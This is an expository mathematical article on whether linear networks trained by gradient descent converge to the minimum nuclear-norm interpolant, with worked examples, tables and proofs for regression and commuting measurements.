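# Do linear networks trained by gradient descent find the minimum nuclear-norm solution? One hidden layer and deeper

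## Linear networks, singular values and the question of which solution is found

An ordinary neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, applies a nonlinear function to every number in the result, and repeats this for each further layer. A linear network leaves out the nonlinear functions, so with L weight matrices it turns an input vector x into W_L ... W_2 W_1 x. Because matrix multiplication is associative, this is the same as multiplying x by a single matrix, W = W_L ... W_1, called the product matrix.

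Extra layers therefore add no new functions. They remove none either, as long as the hidden layers are wide enough: to obtain any square matrix W, set W_1 = W and make every other factor the identity. (A hidden layer narrower than both the input and the output would cap the rank of W. Most of the theory leaves that case out.)

The layers do change training. Gradient descent adjusts the factors, so their product W follows a different path than it would if gradient descent adjusted its entries directly. This hardly matters when only one matrix fits the data. With fewer observations than W has entries, infinitely many matrices, called interpolants, can fit every observation exactly, and the path determines which one training finds. Implicit bias is a preference for some interpolants that comes from the training method rather than from a penalty in the loss.

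Interest in this question comes from larger networks, which often have far more parameters than training examples and still predict well on new data. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, reports a common belief that implicit bias is a key part of the reason. Exact results are scarce for nonlinear networks, but linear networks are simple enough to allow some. The effect is also large enough to see in real data. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, took about 100,000 ratings that 943 people had given to 1,682 films, about 6 per cent of the full table, and filled in the rest by gradient descent. The error on held-out ratings was 0.2631 when they trained two matrices whose product formed the table, compared with 1.000 when they trained the table's entries directly.

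### Singular values, rank and norms

We need ways to measure a matrix to say which interpolant training reaches. Every real matrix W maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid, possibly a flattened one, and the singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ ... ≥ 0 are the lengths of its half-axes. They are also the square roots of the eigenvalues of W^T W, which is how to compute them by hand. For example, if W has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), then W^T W has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25), with eigenvalues 45 and 5, so the singular values are √45 ≈ 6.71 and √5 ≈ 2.24.

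Three measures built on the singular values recur throughout the subject:

- The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Here it is 2.
- The nuclear norm is their sum, here 6.71 + 2.24 ≈ 8.94. For a positive semidefinite matrix, meaning a symmetric one with no negative eigenvalues, singular values and eigenvalues coincide and the nuclear norm equals the trace. The example is not symmetric, and its trace is only 8.
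- The Schatten-p quantity is the sum of the p-th powers of the singular values. For p = 1/2 the example gives 2.59 + 1.50 ≈ 4.09, and for p = 0.1 it gives 2.29. As p falls towards 0, every nonzero singular value contributes nearly 1, so the quantity approaches the rank.

The case p = 1 gives the nuclear norm, and p = 2 gives the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. Unlike the rank, the nuclear norm is convex. Minimising the rank over all matrices that fit some data is computationally hard in general, and minimising the nuclear norm is the standard tractable substitute.

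### Matrix sensing and matrix completion

The usual test problem is matrix sensing, in which the learner sees an unknown matrix W* only through the numbers y_i = trace(A_i^T W*) for known measurement matrices A_1, ..., A_m. Each number is a weighted sum of the entries of W*, with the weights in A_i. Matrix completion is the case where each A_i has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so each measurement gives one entry of W*. The film ratings are an example. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) treats the observed entries as the training set and the average error on the unseen entries as the test error.

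Recovering W* from few measurements is possible only if W* has some structure, usually assumed to be low rank. A d-by-d matrix of rank r has r(2d − r) degrees of freedom (Chou, Maly and Rauhut, 2026, *Compressive Sensing*). For d = 20 and r = 2, the matrix has 76 degrees of freedom but 400 entries.

A 2×2 matrix completion problem is enough to distinguish the measures. Suppose the first row is (1, 2) and the second is (2, z), where z is unobserved. Every value of z gives an interpolant, and three of these stand out.

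| z | Singular values | Rank | Nuclear norm | Schatten-1/2 | Sum of squared entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.56, 1.56 | 2 | 4.12 | 2.85 | 9 |
| 1 | 3, 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.73 | 10 |
| 4 | 5, 0 | 1 | 5 | 2.24 | 25 |

The Euclidean length is smallest at z = 0, the nuclear norm at z = 1, and both the rank and the Schatten-1/2 quantity at z = 4, so "simplest solution" has no single meaning here. If W must also be positive semidefinite, then z is at least 4 and the nuclear norm is the trace 1 + z, so the nuclear norm and the rank are both smallest at z = 4. Much of the theory concerns positive semidefinite matrices, where the two measures can agree in this way, and an experiment in which they agree cannot show which of them governs training.

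### Gradient flow and a first implicit bias

Gradient descent replaces the parameters θ by θ − η∇L(θ), where L(θ) is the loss and η the step size, and repeats. Let η shrink to zero while the number of steps grows in proportion, and the sequence of points becomes a smooth curve that solves

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

This is gradient flow. Theorists prefer it because a differential equation has exact invariants and sometimes exact solutions. Computers can run only gradient descent, which Chou and colleagues describe as a discretisation of the flow.

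An algorithm can lead to some solutions rather than others even without a penalty term, and least squares is a simple example. The problem is to find a vector w that minimises half the sum of (a_i · w − y_i)², where a_1, ..., a_m are data vectors with targets y_i and there are fewer data vectors than unknowns. The gradient is the sum of r_i a_i, where r_i = a_i · w − y_i is the error on example i. Every update is therefore a linear combination of data vectors, so gradient descent started at w = 0 stays in their span.

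Suppose the run ends at an interpolant w*. Any other interpolant has the form w* + z with a_i · z = 0 for every i, so z is perpendicular to the span of the a_i and hence to w*, which lies in that span. By Pythagoras, |w* + z|² = |w*|² + |z|², so w* is the interpolant of least Euclidean norm. The argument works for finite steps as well as for the flow. If the run starts at a nonzero point, the component of that point perpendicular to the data never changes, and the limit is the interpolant closest to the starting point.

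The same reasoning applies when gradient descent trains the entries of a matrix W directly, since those entries form one long vector. In a completion problem the gradient is zero at every unseen position, so unseen entries that start at zero stay there. This gives z = 0 in the table above. It probably also explains the error of 1.000 on the film ratings, which is the relative error of predicting zero everywhere.

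Now change the parameters and keep the data. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses the single equation x_1 + 2x_2 = 1. Direct training from zero ends at (1/5, 2/5). Suppose instead that x_i = u_i² and that gradient flow acts on u. By the chain rule each x_i changes at a rate proportional to its own size:

dx_1/dt = −4 r x_1 and dx_2/dt = −8 r x_2, with r = x_1 + 2x_2 − 1.

The logarithm of x_2 grows twice as fast as that of x_1, so if both coordinates start at α, then x_2 = x_1²/α throughout the run. Substituting this into the equation shows that x_1 tends to 0 and x_2 to 1/2 as α shrinks. For α = 0.01 the end point is about (0.07, 0.47), and for α = 0.000001 it is within a thousandth of (0, 1/2). That limit has the smallest sum of any nonnegative solution, 1/2 compared with 3/5 for the direct run. Squaring the parameters amounts to using a linear network with two equal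 diagonal factors, so depth alone has changed which solution is found, and that solution now depends on the size of the starting values.

### How the product matrix moves

For full matrices the cleanest case is the symmetric one, in which the product is X = UU^T with U square and the measurement matrices are symmetric. Let F(X) be half the sum of squared errors, and let G be its gradient in X, which is the sum of r_i A_i with r_i the error on measurement i. Train U by gradient flow on ½F(UU^T); the factor ½ only sets the speed. If U changes by a small dU, then X changes by dU U^T + U dU^T, and since G is symmetric F changes by 2 trace((GU)^T dU). The gradient of ½F with respect to U is therefore GU, and

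dU/dt = −GU.

The product rule then gives

dX/dt = (dU/dt)U^T + U(dU/dt)^T = −(GX + XG).

The factor U no longer appears, so, as Gunasekar and colleagues stress, the path of X depends only on the initial X, not on which U produced it.

Direct training of X would instead follow dX/dt = −G. Along a unit eigenvector v of X with eigenvalue λ, direct training changes v^T X v at the rate −v^T G v, and the factorised flow changes it at 2λ times that rate. The factorised flow therefore changes X quickly in directions where X is already large and barely changes it where X is tiny. At X = 0 the factorised flow does not change X, whatever the data, so training cannot start there and the theory considers starting points ever closer to zero.

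Training an unsymmetric product W = UV^T can be reduced to the symmetric case. Stacking U on top of V gives a tall matrix Z, and ZZ^T is a positive semidefinite matrix with UU^T and VV^T on the diagonal, W in the upper right corner and W^T in the lower left. If the loss depends only on the W and W^T blocks, training U and V is equivalent to symmetric training of Z. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, use this reduction to treat the symmetric case as the general one. The trace of ZZ^T corresponds to the nuclear norm, because for a given W its smallest possible value is twice the nuclear norm of W.

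However, a theorem's conditions need to be checked again for the large matrix. For example, a full-rank initialization now requires a hidden layer at least as wide as the input and output dimensions combined.

With more than two factors, a conserved quantity takes over part of the work. Gradient flow on the factors of W = W_L ... W_1 reads

dW_l/dt = −(W_L ... W_{l+1})^T G (W_{l−1} ... W_1)^T.

Multiplying this on the right by W_l^T, and the corresponding equation for layer l+1 on the left by W_{l+1}^T, gives the same right-hand side, −(W_L ... W_{l+1})^T G (W_l ... W_1)^T. Adding each resulting equation to its transpose shows that W_l W_l^T and W_{l+1}^T W_{l+1} have the same time derivative, so their difference is constant.

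An initialisation is balanced if the difference is zero for every pair of neighbouring layers, and gradient flow keeps the weights balanced. Setting every layer to the same multiple of the identity is one balanced initialisation. Small random factors are nearly balanced, and the difference becomes negligible relative to the weights once they have grown, because gradient flow never increases it.

When the factors are balanced, the motion of W again depends only on W. For L = 2, the product rule gives dW/dt = −(W_2 W_2^T G + G W_1^T W_1). Under balance, W W^T = W_2 W_1 W_1^T W_2^T = (W_2 W_2^T)², so W_2 W_2^T is the square root of W W^T. Similarly, W_1^T W_1 is the square root of W^T W. Arora and colleagues show that W stays positive semidefinite if the measurements are symmetric and both factors start at the same positive multiple of the identity. Both square roots then equal W, and the equation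 becomes dW/dt = −(WG + GW), which is the symmetric flow.

### Which interpolant?

Let W_∞(α) be the limit to which gradient flow converges when a depth-L linear network starts with a product matrix of size α. The question is which interpolant W_∞(α) approaches as α goes to 0. Training time must go to infinity before α goes to 0, because at any fixed time, shrinking the initialisation pushes the whole trajectory up to that time towards zero, and the network learns nothing. "Infinitesimal initialisation" always refers to this order of limits.

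Papers differ in how they count depth and define scale. Some call a network "two-layer" or "depth 2" where others say it has one hidden layer. Here L is the number of weight matrices, so one hidden layer means L = 2. Gunasekar et al. and Li et al. use α for the size of the product, while Arora et al. and Chou et al. start each factor at α times the identity, so their product starts at α^L times the identity. In *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026), the small parameter multiplies every weight, which has the same effect. Here α is the size of the product. The choice doesn't change the limit as α goes to zero, but it does change any statement about how small α must be. For example, three factors of 0.1 times the identity have a product of 0.001 times the identity.

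Even for these stripped-down networks, Chou and colleagues write that "basic problems are still open". Three answers are on offer:

- On the nuclear-norm view, the limit is the interpolant of least nuclear norm, which Gunasekar and colleagues proved for positive semidefinite products with L = 2 when the symmetric measurement matrices commute (A_i A_j = A_j A_i), the start is a multiple of the identity, and the limit exists and fits the data, and which they conjectured for every full-rank starting matrix.
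- On the rank view, training fits the data as well as it can with a matrix of rank 1 and raises the rank by one each time it gets stuck, a process that led Li and colleagues to a counterexample to the general nuclear-norm conjecture.
- On the initialisation view, no single norm or rank rule covers all cases, because the quantity that training minimises depends on the scale of the start and on its shape, which Vardi describes as the relative magnitudes of the different weights and layers.

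## Ordinary regression, where every account agrees at any depth

Most regression problems are simpler than matrix completion, because every training example includes the whole output. The n training inputs are the rows of a matrix X with d columns, and the matching outputs are the rows of a matrix Y with q columns. The network fits every example when XΘ = Y, where Θ = W^T is the transpose of the product matrix W and has the same singular values. If d > n and the inputs are linearly independent, infinitely many matrices Θ satisfy this equation.

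In ordinary regression, the same interpolant minimizes the nuclear norm, the rank and the Euclidean length. A linear network of any depth also approaches that interpolant from a small enough initialization, as long as training fits the data and the later layers stay bounded.

### One interpolant has the smallest singular values

The interpolant in question is X^+Y, where X^+ = X^T(XX^T)^(−1) is the pseudoinverse of X. Let P = X^+X, which is the matrix that projects onto the row space of X, the span of the training inputs. If Θ is any interpolant, then

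PΘ = X^+XΘ = X^+Y.

So all interpolants have the same projection onto the row space, X^+Y, however they were found. Chatterji and Long (2023) build their analysis on this fact in *Deep Linear Networks can Benignly Overfit when Shallow Ones Do*.

Projecting a matrix cannot raise any of its singular values. The squared singular values of Θ are the eigenvalues of Θ^TΘ, and those of PΘ are the eigenvalues of Θ^TPΘ, since P^TP = P. The difference Θ^TΘ − Θ^TPΘ = Θ^T(I − P)Θ is positive semidefinite, and adding a positive semidefinite matrix never lowers an eigenvalue. Hence σ_i(X^+Y) ≤ σ_i(Θ) for every i and every interpolant Θ.

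Any quantity that increases with the singular values is therefore smallest at X^+Y. These quantities include the nuclear norm, the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), the Schatten-p quantity for every p > 0, and the rank.

If Θ differs from X^+Y, then (I − P)Θ is not zero, so the sum of squared singular values is strictly larger and at least one singular value is larger. X^+Y is therefore the only minimiser of the nuclear norm and of every Schatten-p quantity, but other solutions can have the same rank or the same largest singular value. For example, if the single input (1, 0) has the output (1, 2), the first row of Θ must be (1, 2) and the second row is free.

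| Second row of Θ | Singular values | Rank | Nuclear norm | Sum of squared entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), which gives X^+Y | 2.24, 0 | 1 | 2.24 | 5 |
| (1, −0.5) | 2.24, 1.12 | 2 | 3.35 | 6.25 |
| (2, 1) | 3, 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| (2, 4) | 5, 0 | 1 | 5 | 25 |

Parts of this result are old. Yu and Schuurmans (2012), in *Rank/Norm Regularization with Closed-Form Solutions*, trace the Frobenius case to Penrose in 1956 and extend it to the rank and to every norm that depends only on the singular values. *Closed-Form Solutions to A Category of Nuclear Norm Minimization Problems* (2010) proves that the nuclear-norm minimiser is unique, which is not obvious because the nuclear norm is not strictly convex. *Beyond Moore-Penrose Part I* (2017) notes that more than one solution can minimise the largest singular value.

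With one output (q = 1), Θ is a single column. Its only singular value is its Euclidean length, so its nuclear norm is that length, and every nonzero candidate has rank 1. Several of the theorems below cover only this case, so their conclusion that training finds the "minimum-norm" solution is not evidence for the nuclear norm over the alternatives.

### The part of the first layer that never moves

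Direct training of W from zero ends at X^+Y, by the least-squares argument of the previous section. The factorised network needs a different argument, because its layers do not all stay in the span of the data. The first layer is the exception. Let R = XΘ − Y be the matrix of errors. Under gradient flow on half the sum of squared errors,

dW_1/dt = −(W_L ... W_2)^T R^T X.

Every row of the right-hand side is a combination of rows of X, that is, of training inputs. Multiplying by I − P gives zero, so W_1(I − P) keeps its starting value for the whole run. This is also true of gradient descent with finite steps. If training reaches an interpolant, the product matrix at the end is exactly

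W = (X^+Y)^T + W_L ... W_2 W_1(0)(I − P),

where W_2, ..., W_L have their final values. The start can affect the answer only through the second term, which I − P confines to input directions that no training example contains.

A network with two inputs, one hidden unit and one output shows the size of the effect. It computes v(a x_1 + b x_2), and we train it on the single input (1, 0) with target 1. The minimum-norm solution is x_1. Training never changes b, and it conserves a² − v². If training starts from a = b = 1 and v = 0, the network initially computes zero everywhere but ends at x_1 + 0.79 x_2. With a = b = 0.1 and v = 0, it ends at about x_1 + 0.10 x_2. Starting from the zero function is therefore not enough to reach the minimum-norm solution, but a small first layer helps here.

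For the unwanted term to vanish as W_1(0) shrinks, the later layers must not blow up at the same time. A balanced start rules that out. All layers then share the same nonzero singular values throughout the flow, and the largest singular value of W is s^L, where s is the largest one of each layer. Write M for the largest singular value of X^+Y and ε for that of W_1(0). The formula for W gives

s^L ≤ M + ε s^(L−1),

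so s is at most 1 or M + ε, whichever is larger, and the unwanted term shrinks in proportion to ε. If the start is small but only nearly balanced, the inequality picks up corrections that disappear along with the initialisation scale. The argument works for any depth and any number of outputs. It does assume that training ends at an interpolant.

Chatterji and Long study an initialization that is far from balanced. They draw the first layer's weights at random with a small scale and the last layer's with a large scale, and set the middle layers to the identity. They prove that, if the network is wide enough, training converges, the layers stay bounded, and the extra prediction error from the unwanted term goes to zero with the scale of the first layer. If the first layer starts at exactly zero, the bound matches the known bound for X^+Y. Their bound on the extra error grows with depth.

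Every interpolant has the same projection onto the row space, so fitting the noise in the data does the same damage to all of them. Chatterji and Long conclude that depth does not reduce this damage. They also find no benefit from depth in simulations, since a random first layer is usually a poor guess about the directions the data don't cover.

In Chatterji and Long's simulations of three-layer networks with 100 examples, the trained network came close to X^+Y when the first layer started near zero, but also when only the last layer did. The second result is puzzling, and they do not know how to prove it in general. It can't hold at every width, because the tiny network above started with its last layer at exactly zero and still ended far from the minimum-norm solution.

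### One hidden layer: imbalance and width

The assumption that gradient flow converges to a solution that fits the data can fail even in one dimension. For example, if a network computes uvx, with input 1 and target −1, and starts at u = v = 0.1, gradient flow keeps u = v. The product uv = u² can then never be negative, and both weights decay to zero without fitting the example.

Min, Tarmoun and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks*, show that any difference between the layers cures this. In the scalar case the imbalance δ = u² − v² is constant, and the loss falls at the relative rate 2√(δ² + 4(uv)²), which is at least 2|δ|. Starting at u = 0.11 and v = 0.1 is therefore enough to guarantee that the network fits the target, though slowly. The matrix version, for L = 2 and any number of outputs, uses

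D = W_1 P W_1^T − W_2^T W_2,

which gradient flow also conserves. If D has enough positive or enough negative eigenvalues (as many as the rank of X, or as many as there are outputs), the loss converges exponentially to its minimum. A second sufficient condition is that the starting product is already close enough to the target.

In their experiments, a balanced start converged more slowly than each of three unbalanced starts with the same initial product. Balance makes the motion of the product easy to write down, but this convergence guarantee doesn't apply to a balanced start.

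Min and colleagues then ask when the limit is exactly X^+Y. Assuming convergence, two properties of the start are enough:

- W_2 W_1 gives zero on every input direction perpendicular to the data.
- W_1 sends the directions in the data and the directions perpendicular to it to perpendicular vectors in the hidden layer.

Gradient flow preserves the two properties jointly. The rows of W_2 move only within the span of the hidden vectors produced by the data, so if W_2 initially maps the other hidden vectors to zero, it continues to do so. Neither layer needs to be small. The first property would be sufficient in direct training, but not here. The tiny network started with a product of zero, but its one hidden unit put all hidden vectors on the same line, so the second property failed.

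Checking these properties requires knowing the data, but a wide random network has them approximately. If the hidden layer has h units and the weights are independent with mean 0 and variance 1/h, then W_1 sends each input direction to a hidden vector of length about 1, and any two of these vectors have an inner product of order 1/√h. The two layers are also unbalanced enough for the error to decay to zero at a steady exponential rate. This limits the unwanted overlaps, which can grow only while some error remains.

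Min and colleagues prove that, with high probability and for large enough h, the trained network lies within a constant times 1/√h of X^+Y. The constant grows exponentially with the size of the targets, so the bound is probably far too loose to be useful at ordinary widths. They also trained networks with 500 inputs and one output on 100 examples, at widths from 500 to 10,000 with five runs at each width. The distance to the minimum-norm solution fell like 1/√h, as predicted.

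Large width therefore serves the same purpose here as vanishingly small initialization elsewhere. Individual weights shrink as the width h grows, but the layers as a whole do not.

### Any depth, with one output

Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, prove the depth-L result for networks with one output. If each layer starts at ε times a fixed matrix and gradient flow drives the loss to zero, the solution it converges to approaches X^+y as ε goes to 0, where y is the column of targets. The loss is guaranteed to go to zero if each layer starts at least as large as the next in every direction, meaning that W_l W_l^T − W_{l+1}^T W_{l+1} is positive semidefinite, and positive definite for the last pair of layers. This condition holds, for example, when the fixed matrix is the identity for every layer except the last and zero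 for the last.

Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025) prove the result in *Features are fate* as part of a study of transfer learning, where a network trained on one task is reused for another. Their proof requires the strict gap between every pair of neighbouring layers and has three steps.

1. The gap keeps the product of all layers except the last from losing rank. The gradient of the last layer then cannot vanish while there is still error to remove, so the loss goes to its minimum.
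2. The differences between neighbouring layers are conserved and of order ε². With a single output this forces every layer to within order ε of a rank-1 matrix, and the rank-1 pieces line up by the end of training. As ε shrinks, the whole network comes to compute a multiple of one direction in input space, the leading direction of the first layer. (This step also describes the hidden layers themselves, a separate kind of bias.)
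3. The part of the first layer outside the span of the data stays at its starting size, of order ε, so in the limit the leading direction lies in the span. Only one minimiser of the loss does, and it is X^+y.

The first step also gives a lower bound on the rate at which the loss decays, and this bound is proportional to ε^(2(L−1)). With ε = 0.1, that factor is 0.01 for L = 2 and 0.000001 for L = 4.

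Tahir and colleagues also study a start that is not small, where they train the network on plentiful data from a source task and then continue training all its layers on n examples of a new one. With noise-free labels and n and d both large, the network ends at X^+y for the new data plus the part of the source solution outside the span of the new data. If both tasks have true coefficient vectors of length 1, pretraining beats training from scratch, on average, when the angle between the two vectors is less than 60 degrees.

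### Where the agreement stops

This agreement depends on two features of the set-up. The first is that the layers are full matrices. Yun and colleagues trained two-layer networks on the equation from the previous section, x_1 + 2x_2 = 1, which is equivalent to one input (1, 2) with target 1. As the starting scale shrank, the fully connected network approached the minimum-norm solution, while a diagonal network approached (0, 0.5), as the squared parameters did. A convolutional network, which slides a shared set of weights along the input, went to about (0.33, 0.33). In a diagonal network, the first layer's gradient is the data vector multiplied entry by entry by the later weights. This product is generally outside the span of the data, so the frozen-component argument fails.

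The other feature is that each example includes its whole output. If we choose coordinates for the input space so that the first n axes span the training inputs, the equation XΘ = Y fixes the first n rows of Θ and leaves the other rows free. Setting the free rows to zero is a projection, which cannot increase any singular value.

Matrix completion leaves scattered entries free, and zeros in scattered places are not a projection. In the table above, the first row of Θ was (1, 2) and the second was free. If we also reveal a 2 at the start of the second row, we get the completion problem of the previous section, where the three measures were smallest at three different values of z. An experiment on ordinary regression, with any number of layers or outputs, therefore cannot show that training favors a small nuclear norm over a low rank or a small Euclidean length. Only problems with partial observations,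 such as sensing and completion, can separate the three measures.

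## The view that training minimises the nuclear norm

In 2017, Gunasekar and colleagues proposed that gradient descent on problems with partial observations finds the solution with the minimum nuclear norm. They proved this for positive semidefinite products with L = 2 when the measurements commute, training starts from a vanishing multiple of the identity, and the limit exists and fits the data. They conjectured that it also holds when the measurements don't commute, but Li and colleagues later showed that this is false. The theorem for commuting measurements still stands, and its proof shows how an algorithm can minimise the sum of singular values without computing it.

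### The conjecture

The setting is the symmetric one: X = UU^T with U square, symmetric and linearly independent measurement matrices A_1, ..., A_m, and gradient flow on the squared error. As the first section showed, X then follows

dX/dt = −(GX + XG), with G = r_1 A_1 + ... + r_m A_m and r_i = trace(A_i X) − y_i.

Let X_∞(α) be the limit, as time goes to infinity, of the flow started at αX_init, where X_init is a fixed positive semidefinite matrix of full rank. The conjecture is that if X_∞(α) converges to a matrix X̂ as α goes to 0, and X̂ fits every measurement, then X̂ has the minimum nuclear norm among all positive semidefinite matrices that fit every measurement.

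The full-rank condition is there because the flow multiplies U by an invertible matrix at every finite time, so the rank of X never rises. A start of rank 3 could not reach an interpolant of rank 4, so it would constrain the solution. Shrinking α rescales the start without changing its shape.

The condition that X̂ fits the data can fail, as it did for the balanced scalar network with target −1. Gunasekar and colleagues argue that such failures are rare when some positive semidefinite matrix fits the data, because gradient flow ends at a local minimum from almost every starting point, and with a square U every local minimum of this loss is global.

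The conjecture assumes nothing about the data. The measurements need not be random, come from a low-rank matrix, or be numerous enough for recovery. Gunasekar and colleagues treat recovery as a separate question, which depends on whether a small nuclear norm suits the problem. They expected the conjecture to hold "perhaps with some additional technical conditions or corrections".

### One measurement

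With a single measurement matrix A, the residual r is a number and the flow has an explicit solution. Let s_t be minus the integral of r from time 0 to t. Then

X_t = exp(s_t A) X_0 exp(s_t A),

where the exponential of a symmetric matrix keeps its eigenvectors and replaces each eigenvalue λ by e^λ.

When A = diag(2, 1), y = 2 and X_0 = αI, the off-diagonal entries of X stay at zero, and the diagonal entries follow dx_1/dt = −4r x_1 and dx_2/dt = −2r x_2. As with the squared parameters in the first section, the initial values fix a relation between the two entries, here x_1 = x_2²/α. Training ends where this curve meets the line 2x_1 + x_2 = 2.

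| α | x_1 | x_2 | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.610 | 0.781 | 1.390 |
| 0.01 | 0.951 | 0.098 | 1.049 |
| 0.0001 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 1.005 |
| limit | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The smallest possible trace is 1, and only diag(1, 0) has it. For small α, the trace exceeds this minimum by about √α/2. Training the entries of X directly from zero would end at diag(0.8, 0.4), with trace 1.2, so the factorised run with α = 1 ends with a larger trace than direct training. Factorising the matrix gives a small nuclear norm here only because the initialisation is small.

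For a general A and a positive y, s must go to infinity as α goes to 0, since otherwise X would be too small to fit y. The eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalue λ_max then dominate X. Fitting y with the least trace also requires X to lie entirely in those directions, because trace(AX) is at most λ_max times the trace of X, with equality only in that case. Any full-rank start works because it has a positive component along every eigenvector.

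Convergence can be very slow as α shrinks, however. Suppose A = diag(1, 0.9) and y = 1. The two directions grow at nearly the same rate, and now x_2 = α^0.1 x_1^0.9. The limit as α → 0 is (1, 0), but the run ends at about (0.73, 0.30) with α = 10^-4 and at about (0.87, 0.14) with α = 10^-8. Both traces, 1.030 and 1.014, are close to the minimum of 1. A nearly minimal nuclear norm is therefore weak evidence that the matrix is near its limit.

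### Commuting measurements

The proof for several commuting measurements has three steps.

**The closed form.** Write A*(s) for s_1 A_1 + ... + s_m A_m, and let s_t be minus the integral of the residual vector r from time 0 to t. Then

X_t = exp(A*(s_t)) X_0 exp(A*(s_t)).

We can check this by differentiating. The time derivative of A*(s_t) is −G. Because the A_i commute, A*(s_t) commutes with G, so the derivative of exp(A*(s_t)) is −G exp(A*(s_t)), just as for ordinary numbers. The product rule then gives dX/dt = −GX − XG.

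**A test for least trace.** Suppose X is a positive semidefinite interpolant and there is a vector ν such that

- I − A*(ν) is positive semidefinite, and
- (I − A*(ν))X = 0.

Together with the requirement that X fits the data, these are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the least-trace problem. They guarantee that X is optimal. For any positive semidefinite interpolant Z, trace(A*(ν)Z) = ν · y, and therefore

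trace(Z) − ν · y = trace((I − A*(ν))Z) ≥ 0.

The same expression is zero for X, so trace(X) = ν · y ≤ trace(Z). The vector ν is a dual certificate, which proves that no other interpolant Z has a smaller trace.

**The limit.** Commuting symmetric matrices share an orthonormal basis of eigenvectors. If X_0 = αI, then X stays diagonal in that basis, and its k-th eigenvalue at the end of training is x_k = α exp(2a_k), where a_k is the k-th eigenvalue of A*(s_∞). Take logarithms and divide by log(1/α):

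2a_k / log(1/α) = 1 + log(x_k) / log(1/α).

The left side is the k-th eigenvalue of A*(ν) for ν = 2s_∞/log(1/α). (Gunasekar and colleagues have no factor of 2 because they start U, rather than X, at αI.) Let α go to 0. If x_k tends to a positive number, the right side tends to 1. If x_k tends to 0, its logarithm is eventually negative, so the right side is below 1. In the limit, A*(ν) therefore meets both conditions of the test, because none of its eigenvalues exceeds 1 and those along the directions in which X̂ is nonzero equal 1.

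In the example with A = diag(2, 1), ν is 0.495 at α = 0.01 and 0.4997 at α = 0.0001, and it tends to 1/2 as α goes to 0. The matrix A*(1/2) = diag(1, 1/2) has a 1 in the direction where the solution stays nonzero in this limit and a smaller entry in the direction where it goes to zero.

The argument has a small gap, since ν might not converge as α shrinks. The argument still works if the largest eigenvalue of A*(ν) is at most 1 + ε, with ε going to 0. Then ν · y ≤ (1 + ε) trace(Z) for every positive semidefinite interpolant Z. Since ν · y = trace(A*(ν)X̂) tends to trace(X̂), it follows that trace(X̂) ≤ trace(Z). Arora and colleagues use a similar argument, which also doesn't need a convergent certificate. A second gap is that s_t can diverge within a single run, for example when a measurement forces an eigenvalue to be zero. Stopping at a late but finite time avoids this.

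The theorem assumes that the limit exists. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) gives a general proof of convergence for a wider class of problems, those with what it calls commuting parametrisations. Arora and colleagues also show that the theorem holds for an ordinary product W_2W_1 when both factors start at the same multiple of the identity, and they extend it to deeper networks.

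### What commuting measurements can and cannot see

In the shared basis, every A_i is diagonal, so the measurements and the trace depend only on the diagonal of X. The matrix problem therefore reduces to finding a vector with the smallest sum among the nonnegative vectors that satisfy m linear equations. Zhao also describes the diagonal case as a repeat of the squared-parameter case.

The theorem starts from the identity matrix, but the reduction works for any full-rank X_init. The k-th diagonal entry then starts at a positive multiple of α and still grows by a factor of exp(2a_k). The extra constant disappears when we divide by log(1/α) and let α go to zero. So the full conjecture holds for commuting measurements.

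It also shows when a small nuclear norm leads to a low rank. If the vector problem has a unique solution, that solution has at most m nonzero entries, so starting from the identity gives a matrix of rank at most m. If the solution is not unique, the rank can be as high as possible. Suppose we observe both diagonal entries of a 2×2 matrix and both are 1. Every positive semidefinite interpolant has the form

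[1, b; b, 1], with b between −1 and 1,

and all of them have trace 2. From αI the flow ends at b = 0, which has rank 2, although b = 1 would give rank 1. If the start is α times the matrix with b = 0.5, it ends at b = 0.5. The theorem is true in both cases but doesn't tell us which matrix to expect.

A formula for positive α explains the choice. Starting from αI, the closed form says that log X_∞ − log(α)I is a combination of the A_i, and this is the optimality condition for minimising

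log(1/α) · trace(X) + trace(X log X − X)

over all positive semidefinite interpolants. As α shrinks, the trace comes to dominate. The remaining term only breaks ties, and it breaks them in favour of evenly spread eigenvalues, so it works against low rank. Wu and Rebeschini (2021), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Sensing via Mirror Descent*, reach an explicit description of the limit for commuting measurements by a different route. They analyse mirror descent, the finite-step version of mirror flow, and show that gradient descent on a full-rank factorisation approximates it to first order in the step size.

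Few practical problems have commuting measurements. In symmetric matrix completion, the measurements of two entries commute only if the entries share no row or column index. The completion problem from the first section, with observed entries (1, 1) and (1, 2), fails this test. An unsymmetric matrix can be reduced to the symmetric case by stacking its factors, and the measurements then commute only if no two observed entries lie in the same row or column. Under this condition, the table of film ratings could contain at most one rating per person.

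### The residuals drop out, but the step size does not

The proof says nothing about how the residuals behave over time. It uses only the fact that X stays within the family of matrices

exp(A*(s)) X_0 exp(A*(s)), for some vector s,

and that the run ends at an interpolant. Any other history of residuals that ended at an interpolant would do just as well. The flow could follow a single measurement at a time, chosen at random, as an idealised version of stochastic gradient descent. It could also minimise certain other losses in place of the squared error. The end point might differ if several interpolants have the least trace, but its trace would be the same.

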